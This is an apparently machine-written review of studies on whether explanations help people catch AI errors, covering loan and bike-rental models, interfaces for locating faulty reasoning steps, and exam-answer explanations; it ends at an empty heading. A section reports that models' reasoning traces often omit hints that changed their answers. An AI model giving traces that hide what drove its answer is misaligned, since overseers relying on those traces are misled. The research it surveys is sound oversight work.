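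Simpler causes are possible. All five kinds of explanation described how the program reached its prediction, and none gave evidence about whether the prediction was true. A person who asks five questions and gets five reasons for the same answer may reasonably become more confident in it. Some participants asked the agent whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the program's prediction, they may have taken that as a second opinion. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the researchers had planned for a 30-minute task. They paid £4 plus five pence for each correct decision, and that bonus gave a participant who had already spent an hour on the task little reason to keep questioning the advice.

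Even a proper test of the illusion would be hard to interpret. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, yet said in interviews that it had improved. The explanations showed them how much more there was to know, so they raised their standard for "good understanding". A lower rating after a test may therefore partly reflect a higher standard. Ratings can also rise in studies that don't test what people have learned. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of 128 people, adding explanations written by a language model to charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26.

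### A bike-rental model with faults to find

The loan study gave participants no identifiable faults to find. The program was wrong about three applicants, but perhaps only because they were unusual, and the explanations may have contained no clue to the errors. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, addressed this by building a model whose faults would show up in its explanations.

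The model predicts how many bikes people will rent in a given hour from features such as temperature, humidity, wind speed and time of day. It is an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. A plot for each feature shows how much any value adds to or subtracts from the prediction, so users can see the model's actual calculation instead of relying on an estimate such as SHAP.

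Kruschel and colleagues trained this model on only a small part of the available data. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual number of rentals, rose from about 80 to about 130. Some plots also became implausible, including one that showed higher demand in strong winds. Most people know that fewer people cycle in such weather, so they could suspect a fault there without knowing anything about machine learning.

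The 42 participants had at least a year of work experience and jobs that involved decisions in areas such as marketing or operations. Everyone could see the model's predictions and plots. One group could also ask a language-model assistant about them, while the other had a page of written questions and answers. The researchers based this page on questions from earlier tests and on the topics the assistant could cover, so it was a stronger alternative to chat than most such experiments provide.

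In the experiment's learning phase, participants predicted the number of bikes rented in each of 16 one-hour periods, seeing the true number after each prediction. The model predicted eight of these hours well and eight badly. The researchers had picked the bad cases from ranges where the model differed greatly from a version trained on all the data. In the prediction phase that followed, participants predicted rentals for new, comparable cases without feedback or help, and earned a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy.

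Participants then answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. The second set came close to fault localisation for a learned pattern. For each question in that set, they chose which of six ranges of a feature, such as bands of wind speed, the model got badly wrong. The correct answer was the range where the model differed most from the fully trained version.

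| Measure | Chat | Written guidance | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error in predicted rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | Model alone: 120.56 |
| Questions about how the model works | 0.50 correct | 0.47 correct | Guessing: 0.20 |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 0.34 correct | 0.31 correct | Guessing: 0.17 |

Together, the two groups had a mean error of 99.31, about 18% lower than the model's 120.56 (*p* < 0.001), whereas people in the loan study did worse than the program advising them. But the bike participants had important advantages. They knew from the start that the model was imperfect, and they had seen the true answers for 16 cases, half of which the model had predicted badly. Seeing so many bad predictions may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a typical working system.

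Participants could also beat the model without finding its faults. Suppose the true number of rentals is 300, the model predicts 420, and a participant's own guess is 200. If she splits the difference, she will answer 310, which is off by only 10, without knowing why the model was wrong. On the questions directly about faults, participants averaged about 2.6 correct answers out of eight, when guessing would have given about 1.3, so they had learned something about where the model failed but missed most of its faults.

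The plots, the feedback and ordinary knowledge about cycling could all have contributed to this. Every participant had all three, so the study can't separate their effects. Every group also had an assistant or written guidance, so it is unclear whether either kind of help made a difference.

### How much 42 people can show

Chat and written guidance did not differ significantly on any measure. Kruschel and colleagues add that, because the observed effect was so small, they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. Their own figures do not justify this. For the questions about faults, the test statistic was *t* = 0.60, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. This gives

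difference = 0.34 − 0.31 = 0.03

standard error = 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05

95% interval = 0.03 ± (2.02 × 0.05), or about −0.07 to 0.13.

The data are compatible with chat users finding anywhere from about half a fault fewer, out of eight, to about one more than the written-guidance group. That group scored 0.14 above chance, so a true gain of 0.13, or about one fault, would nearly double what people learned about the model's faults. A gain of that size would matter, but an experiment with 42 people can easily miss it. With about twice as many participants, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.10.

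The interval for prediction accuracy is similarly wide. The chat group's average error was 2.86 rentals higher, but the true difference could be anything from about 10 lower to 15 higher.

A larger sample might still find no benefit in this setup, for several reasons. Participants made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The plots may have been clear enough already, and the written page answered many of the questions people would have asked in a chat. These conditions would explain a small effect in this task, but a chat might help more with a model that has no readable plots. Kruschel and colleagues present the results as preliminary and plan a full study that adds such a model, a group with no assistance and a more realistic error rate.

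### Making people think before they accept

Fluent explanations may encourage people to accept advice too readily. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested one possible remedy, cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. For example, the program might withhold its advice until the user has made her own decision. These features reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

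This is a problem for anyone who chooses an interface by asking users which they prefer. The physicians and policy researchers who told Lakkaraju and colleagues that they wanted conversations were describing something easy to use, but an effective check on over-reliance may feel like an obstacle. Such a check also takes time, and a physician who has to write down her own estimate before seeing each of 50 readmission scores may stop using the program.

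Forcing people to decide first is not always enough, either. Everyone in the loan study did so, and most still gave up correct answers when the program disagreed and gave reasons. The evaluative chat also prompted participants to reflect by comparing those reasons with their own. Its users were not significantly better than button-chat users at rejecting wrong advice, and they accepted correct advice slightly less often. He and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have caused some under-reliance. Evaluations of a forcing function should therefore measure how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice.

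Neither the loan study nor the bike-rental study tested domain experts. For the loan study, He and colleagues chose a topic that most people roughly understand, and Kruschel and colleagues chose bike rental for a similar reason. Testing non-experts is normal in this field. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. A loan officer might have recognised that an applicant's irregular income was typical of seasonal work and asked the program about it. Most participants had no such knowledge to check a fluent explanation against. But an officer who handles many applications a day might not ask anything.

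The closest comparison of a chat and a dashboard using trained participants is very small. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, asked a radiotherapist and four students of medicine and other health subjects to use both with a model that predicts heart disease. The researchers excluded another five people's responses during quality checks. Asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five gave the right answer with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the charts for one patient and for all patients were next to each other. That confusion could easily mislead someone looking for the cause of a wrong prediction. The chat also confused one participant, who named the language model running the conversation when asked what kind of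 model made the predictions. The researchers did not ask anyone to find a wrong prediction.

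## Step-by-step answers from language models: interfaces for finding the faulty step

Most of the explanations in the loan study described a classifier from the outside, based on tests of how its output changed. A language model can instead write out steps before it answers. This reasoning trace seems to let a checker approve or reject intermediate claims one at a time, as TEIRESIAS let the physician do. A reader who finds that a step is false has located a fault in the written argument.

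Long traces make the faulty step hard to find. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *RETRACE* that one small model averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on mathematical questions. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a sample trace. They complained that it was long and repetitive and had no summary. Some could not match conclusions to premises, because the model had gone back to revise earlier steps or had jumped ahead. A faulty step reads much like the correct ones around it, and the number that shows it is wrong may be thirty sentences earlier.

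Many users never see the full trace. When Chen and colleagues surveyed seven providers in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary in their chat products, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself. A summary is quicker to read but may omit the faulty step.

### A missing conversion, as text and as a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, give the following problem as an example. A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. What is its area in square feet? Suppose a model produces this solution, which contains one planted error:

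> 1. The width is 10 tiles of 6 inches each, or 60 inches.
> 2. A foot is 12 inches, so the width is 60 / 12 = 5 feet.
> 3. The length is 20 tiles of 6 inches each, or 120 inches.
> 4. The area is the width times the length, so it is 5 × 120 = 600 square feet.

Every multiplication and division is correct, but the solution never converts the length from 120 inches to 10 feet, which would make the area 50 square feet. Someone might detect the error just by knowing that 600 square feet is the size of a small flat. To localise it, they have to notice that the 5 in step 4 is in feet and the 120 is in inches, although the step gives no units for either.

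Here is the same solution as a graph of values and operations:

```
10 tiles --(× 6 in)--> 60 inches  --(÷ 12)--> 5 feet --+

+--(×)--> 600 square feet
20 tiles --(× 6 in)--> 120 inches ---------------------+
```

The width and the length must both be converted from inches to feet, so the two branches of the graph should look alike. The lower branch has no division by 12, and a reader can see that it is missing without redoing any arithmetic. A graph would help less if the solution had used the wrong number of inches in a foot for both measurements, because the branches would match and the reader would need to know the right number to find the error.

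### Four displays of the same solutions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether such displays help people check solutions. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and kept the results of 125, dropping four who had worked implausibly fast or slowly. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats:

- plain text, with the steps in paragraphs;
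- stepped text, which displayed one step at a time and had buttons for moving forward and back;
- pseudo-code, which turned each step into a line resembling a computer program;
- a graph like the one above, which students could also play through in stages.

Nine of the ten solutions contained a deliberately inserted fault, each of a different kind: a miscalculation, a miscount, a wrong value taken from the problem, a contradiction, a missing step, invented information, a bad unit conversion, a wrong operator and a wrong formula. The tenth was correct. Students judged each solution right or wrong and, if they thought it was wrong, typed the number of the faulty step.

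| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students judged solutions and identified the faulty step significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how well students judged solutions. The paper's abstract also reports faster responses with the interactive formats, but no two formats differed significantly in time.

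The paper reports the same test statistic and *p*-value (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) for the overall comparisons of judgement, localisation and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The separate comparisons with plain text have different values and can still support the conclusions about judgement and localisation.

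The formats did not differ significantly for any single kind of fault. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefit applies to logical errors in general, since the interactive formats scored higher for most kinds. But each format had only about 31 judgements of each kind of fault, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It can't show whether graphs are especially good at exposing missing steps, as the tile example might suggest.

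Besides laying out the steps differently, the interactive formats added a summary of the problem's key figures and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. The plain text had neither. A static page with a summary and colours might have worked just as well, but the study did not test one.

### When nearly every solution is wrong

Because nine in ten solutions were faulty, a student who marked every solution as faulty would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious.

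| Student | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy if 9 in 10 are wrong | Accuracy if 1 in 10 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective | 70% | 10% | 72% | 88% |
| Suspicious | 85% | 60% | 80.5% | 44.5% |

The suspicious student does better under the study's conditions but would be a poor checker of a system that is usually right. The two scores in the fourth column are close to the actual results for plain and stepped text, so the improvement from stepping could, in principle, come mostly from students being more suspicious.

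Simple arithmetic limits how far this explanation can go. With nine faulty solutions and one correct one,

accuracy = 0.9 × catch rate + 0.1 × (1 − false alarm rate).

The graph group's accuracy of 85.6% means that its catch rate was between 84.0% (if nobody raised a false alarm) and 95.1% (if everybody did). For plain text, the range is 70.6% to 81.7%. The graph group therefore caught more errors than the plain-text group, whatever the two groups' false alarm rates were. The ranges for stepped text and pseudo-code overlap with the range for plain text, so accuracy alone does not show whether those groups also caught more errors.

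The false alarm rates are too uncertain to compare because each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgements per format. Even if two formats had the same true rate of 20%, their measured rates could differ by 20 points by chance.

Localisation is better evidence, because being suspicious of a solution isn't enough to identify the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right 14% to 25% of the time. Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether their localisation figures cover all the faulty solutions or only those that students had marked wrong, but the graph group did better than the plain-text group in either case.

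Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to include every kind of fault without tiring the students, since a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions. They could instead have given each student five faulty solutions and five correct ones, and varied the kinds of fault from student to student.

The students were also closer to domain experts than the loan study's participants were, because they knew the subject. All had completed a mathematics course beyond high school, and the problems were for children in grades 3 to 8. Zhou and colleagues compare the students to programmers who review other people's code. But the students could have solved most of these problems in about a minute, then looked for where the written solution differed from their own. A physician usually can't rework a diagnosis that quickly, and two physicians may disagree about which step is wrong.

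Stepping through a solution is interaction but not dialogue. A student puzzled by step 4 of the tile problem could go back to step 3, but could not ask why the model had converted the width and not the length. The researchers had generated every page in advance, and the buttons only controlled how much of it was visible. The study therefore supports better displays, but it did not test whether asking questions would help. In the Covid study, people found disagreements about as well from proof trees as by dialogue when the trees contained the relevant information. A chat interface might therefore work better than plain text but no better than a good graph, so it should be tested against both.

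### Traces with a hundred steps

A graph of six steps fits on a screen, but real traces can exceed a hundred steps. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to direct users to suspicious steps in traces of that length. One of their examples is a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is valid given that date, but Hubble was launched in 1990, so the answer is two years too low.

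ReasonDiag first uses a language model to split a reasoning trace into sentences, select those that make a checkable claim, and work out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks the facts in these steps by searching the web for supporting and conflicting evidence. To check the logic, it has a language model translate each step and its premises into formulas, and a separate program tests whether the step follows from the premises. ReasonDiag flags a step in red if it fails either check. The checks are deliberately strict, so it also flags a step if the search finds no evidence or if the step relies on an unstated assumption.

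Red arcs connect a flagged step to the later steps that depend on it. A step that passes both checks but depends on a flagged one gets a red outline. In the Hubble example, the date would be red and the subtraction would be outlined in red. A user who doubts the final answer can follow the arcs back to the step where the error began, much as MYCIN's users could trace how it reached a conclusion with the HOW command.

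Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's automatic checks on 13 traces in which human annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80.1% of the faulty sentences in a trace, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Two simpler methods only prompted GPT-5 to look for errors. The better of these found 65.8% of the faulty sentences, and 43.2% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

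Suppose a trace has 100 checkable sentences, of which 10 are faulty. At its average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, 8 of them faulty and 18 sound. The user would inspect 26 sentences instead of 100, but might miss the two faults among the 74 unflagged sentences. Inspecting the flags can be quicker than checking 26 separate sentences. About 44% of the false flags arose because the program misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it, so clearing one flag could clear several others.

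Sixteen people from a university then used ReasonDiag on two traces. One of them, a mathematics undergraduate, followed the red lines back from the wrong final answer of a 97-step calculation. She found a step where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but had left the thousands digit unchanged. In the other trace, about baseball statistics, a participant noticed that the model had introduced a figure with "I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact, without new evidence or any sign of doubt.

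Participants gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps. One said working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool works better than reading plain text, but nobody in this evaluation used plain text alone. The ratings also don't measure how many faults participants found or how often they wrongly accepted a flag.

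Felder and colleagues studied ReTrace, which organises a reasoning trace without trying to find its errors. A language model divides the trace into phases, such as restating the problem, reaching a first solution and checking it, and writes a summary of each. Users see the summaries first and can open any phase to read the original text. In the study, eighteen people each examined three traces, one as plain text, one as nested blocks and one as a timeline.

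With plain text, 17 of the 18 participants correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, compared with 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Since nearly everyone succeeded with plain text, no display could have improved the result much. With ReTrace, participants tended to write better summaries of the model's strategy and found the work easier, although they were not significantly faster. These benefits are for understanding a trace, and the study did not ask anyone to find a fault in one.

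### Sound steps behind an answer with another cause

All of these tools help people check the text of a trace, but a trace may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital because her record includes a colleague's remark that she "will be back within a week". If the only reasons in the trace are her age and that she lives alone, the physician could approve every step and never learn that the remark influenced the prediction.

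Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind by Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the builders of ReasonDiag. When a hint had influenced the answer, the trace mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

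Both of those models date from early 2025. Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, including several newer ones, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied with the kind of hint. Across all the models, only 53.9% of the influential hints that invited the model to agree with a suggested answer were acknowledged in the traces.

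These percentages depend partly on how one judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to dismiss for this reason.

In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the final answers' explanations did. A user who reads only the final explanation may therefore miss a cause that appears in the trace. The summaries that several providers show instead of the trace could also omit it.

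*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's reasoning could involve the hint every time, even if only some of its traces mention it. In support, the paper reports that the chance of finding at least one trace that mentions the hint rises steadily with the number of attempts. It rises sharply for hints attributed to a professor but barely rises for hints hidden in metadata, whereas random variation should have produced similar growth for both. However, only 36% of the mentions reported by the paper's automatic judge were real, and the judge found only 31% of the real ones.

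In either case, the trace doesn't show what caused the answer, which is a problem for someone looking for a fault. The distinction matters more for dialogue, because if the trace only left the cause out, another attempt or a well-chosen question might reveal it.

Even a trace that did shape the answer can mislead readers about how it did so. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which earlier step had influenced a later one, and compared their choices with the measured effects of counterfactual changes. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time. ReasonDiag's red lines don't solve this problem, because they show how statements in the text depend on each other according to a language model that read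 it. Those dependencies may not match how the steps influenced one another when the trace was generated.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. In the tile problem, a complete series of valid steps proves that the area is 50 square feet, even if the model copied the answer from somewhere. In the physician's case, age and living alone make a return to hospital more likely but don't prove that it will happen, so a trace without errors doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is right. She also can't tell from the trace whether a remark in the next patient's record will change the model's answer.

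For some structured tasks, a system can be built so that its steps produce the answer. Young cites a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. An error in the program can therefore cause a wrong answer, as an error in one of MYCIN's rules could. The pseudo-code in Zhou and colleagues' study looked like such a program, but it was only another way to display a solution that already existed.

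### Researchers checking claims against papers

Another approach is to check an answer against evidence from outside the model, which is useful however the model reached the answer. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 scientists and engineers from NASA who used a language model to work with four papers about Mars exploration. Each participant edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing the four papers and the other defending one of them against criticism.

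While editing, participants could ask a chat assistant about the papers. In the ordinary version, they could click on a sentence in a reply to see the passage it came from. The other version, PaperTrail, divided each reply into separate claims and matched them with claims and evidence in the papers. It marked unsupported claims and listed relevant claims the reply had left out. Everyone used one version for the first draft and the other for the second.

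Participants' trust in the language model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary version, a significant difference (*p* = 0.015). Their reliance on the drafts hardly changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured it by how much of the original wording survived:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes / length of the longer version).

For example, if someone replaced 50 words of a 200-word text, the score would be 0.75. The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference.

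This measure doesn't distinguish corrections from other edits. A researcher who corrected the one false figure in a 200-word draft would score 0.995, which looks like almost total reliance. Another who rephrased half of the words but left the false figure alone would score 0.5. The drafts had no seeded faults, and the study did not count how many errors participants found, so it can't show whether PaperTrail helped them find any or whether their lower trust was deserved.

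The conditions made careful checking difficult. Martin-Boyle and colleagues advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. One said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and check its output less. The system was also slow to reply, and participants rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary version. The researchers had excluded anyone who knew the four papers well, so the participants were experienced scientists working with unfamiliar material. A specialist in Mars missions might have recognised a wrong crew size or cost without opening the source.

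## Exam problems with wrong answers: which explanations mislead people

The NASA scientists who used PaperTrail could check a claim by opening a paper. Many people who ask a language model a hard question have no source to check, so they have to judge the answer by its explanation. Palod and colleagues tested this situation with problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most didn't know enough to solve the problem.

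### One answer, five presentations

The participants were high school graduates recruited online, about 25 in each of five groups. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, and the other four varied at random. All the answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

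The groups differed in what they saw besides the problem and the answer.

- The answer-only group saw nothing else.
- The trace group saw the model's whole reasoning trace.
- The summary group saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, similar to what several providers show their users.
- The one-sided group saw an argument of up to 250 words that the answer was correct. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote it under instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
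- The two-sided group saw up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct, followed by up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. DeepSeek-V3 wrote both.

One problem is to evaluate an integral. The model chose π²/4 − 2, which is correct, and the supporting argument gives a valid derivation. The opposing argument lists ways in which a derivation could go wrong. For example, taking one intermediate value as −1 instead of 1 would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. This is true, but it is not evidence that the model made that mistake. Students who can work out the intermediate value will dismiss the objection, but others may start to doubt a correct answer.

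### Which explanations helped?

| Explanation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Difference | Accuracy | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 6 points | 53% | 47% |
| Trace | 46% | 25% | 21 points | 60% | 42% |
| Summary | 49% | 34% | 15 points | 57% | 44% |
| One-sided | 42% | 26% | 16 points | 58% | 44% |
| Two-sided | 53% | 32% | 21 points | 60% | 41% |

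The catch rates here come from the paper's figures for how many wrong answers people accepted. Its separate figures for accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) provide a check. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the catch rate, so

catch rate = (2 × accuracy) − recall.

For the answer-only group, this gives (2 × 53.8) − 60.9, or about 47%. The other groups are at 45% with the trace, 48% with the summary, 42% with the one-sided argument and 53% with both sides. These are all within about a point of the table. The differences probably arise because the two sets of figures are based on slightly different numbers of participants.

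So people missed about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. Each catch rate rests on about 100 judgements, which makes the standard error of the difference between two groups

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

The two-sided group caught 7 points more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group and 11 points more than the one-sided group. Both differences could easily be chance, as could any difference of less than about 14 points.

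People shown the trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people shown the two-sided explanation. In both groups, the catch rate and the false alarm rate differed by 21 points. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary and two-sided groups both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper says only the two-sided group did. False trust was lower with all four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone.

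The paper's criticism of reasoning traces is also too strong. It calls them persuasive but not informative, meaning that they make people accept answers, right or wrong. But people who saw the trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers than the answer-only group did, and no more of the wrong ones. That 15-point difference is about two standard errors, and no other group differed more from the answer-only group in these results. The criticism fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, although the increase in wrong ones is well within chance.

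The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. It gives two significant results in favour of the two-sided explanation. People who saw it were more accurate than the answer-only group (*p* = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (*p* = 0.017). They did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than the answer-only, trace or summary groups.

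Even the two significant results call for caution. They come from a set of 12 comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The model's intervals are also surprisingly narrow. Its interval for the odds of accepting a wrong answer is 1.11 to 2.70 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both sides. A calculation from the raw counts, treating every judgement as independent, gives a range of about 0.89 to 2.75. Each participant made eight judgements, and allowing for this should normally widen the interval.

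The two-sided explanation may still be the best of the five. An experiment would need roughly 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point gain in the catch rate.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument and 56.5% of the time for the trace, even though a different model had written the argument without access to how DeepSeek-R1 worked. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and were correct 67% of the time. Unconvincing traces may have helped people notice wrong answers, or people who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have been less willing to call its trace helpful.

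### People who knew the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing expertise. The table shows how often their judgements were correct.

| Explanation | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
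| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with the two-sided one. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with the two-sided explanation. If these patterns are real, two-sided explanations could help people who are unsure but harm people who know the subject, by making them doubt a sound judgement.

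The numbers are too small to show that. The published percentages imply that people who said they knew the answer made only 13 judgements in the two-sided group, compared with 35 in the answer-only group. Those people also had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the table can't separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of committing to an answer first. Results from school leavers who feel sure about one physics problem are also weak evidence about specialists.

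### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, deliberately added errors to a model's reasoning, whereas DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were its own. They also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. They recruited 800 people online. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases it lacked a necessary step, contradicted itself or included a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

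Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it matched the situation's label in the source dataset. Such a label is a weaker standard of correctness than the answer to a physics problem.

| Reasoning | Flagged as faulty | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong | Trust |
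| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest fault to notice, because readers have to know what should be there, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail is visible on the page. People who missed a fault trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning, while those who flagged one trusted it much less (1.99). Missing steps also seem to be common in practice. When the researchers used an automatic judge to examine reasoning from six models, it found more missing steps than contradictions or invented details.

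People flagged more errors when the verdict was wrong, in both faulty and sound reasoning. When the verdict was right, they flagged an average of 46% of the faulty reasoning and 4% of the sound reasoning. When it was wrong, they flagged 69% and 27%. The difference is 42 points in both cases, so a verdict they disliked seems to have made people more suspicious of all the reasoning without making them better at picking out the faulty cases. However, "sound" reasoning for a wrong verdict must go wrong somewhere, so some of the flags in that 27% may have been justified.

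Park and colleagues varied the tone by adding hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident ones such as "definitely" and "obvious". Participants flagged errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while their trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. However, those three rates average about 46%, and people flagged about 58% of the faulty reasoning overall, so the tone figures must include sound reasoning too. Part of the drop could therefore come from participants wrongly flagging sound reasoning less often.

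A more specific question might help people find missing steps, but the researchers tested this only with a language model as the checker. When they asked it only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the model found 31% of the omissions. Describing the three kinds of fault raised this to 79%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. Telling the model to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 50%. In a dialogue, the equivalent would be to ask the system which unstated assumptions its conclusion depends on, and an expert is in a better position than most to judge the reply.

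### Evidence without a recommendation

The two-sided explanation still begins with the AI's answer, and the user reacts to it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argued for replacing that arrangement with what he calls evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. The user chooses a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over a rival.

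*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of diagnosing a mark on the skin. An ordinary system gives one diagnosis and justifies it. An evaluative system sets aside the unlikely conditions and presents several plausible ones, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, with the evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects melanoma can begin with melanoma. The paper acknowledges that this approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

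To put this into practice, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a finding gives to a hypothesis is

weight = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability of the finding if it is false).

Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 20% of the other marks a clinic sees. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, is the feature's weight. The weight is positive, so an irregular border is evidence for melanoma. A second feature that appears in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other marks has a weight of about −1.4, so it is evidence against melanoma. A doctor can compare each weight with what she knows about the disease, and a weight with the wrong sign could lead her to a fault in the system.

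The paper compared this approach with two alternatives, a system that made recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People using the evaluative system made more accurate decisions and over-relied on it less than people who received recommendations, but they rejected good advice slightly more often. They also under-relied on it less than people who saw only explanations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), which reviews this comparison, adds that decisions took no longer. It also describes a stricter design that shows evidence only if the user asks for it. A busy physician might then see no evidence, which brings back the problem of users who never question a system.

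### Two advisers and a judge

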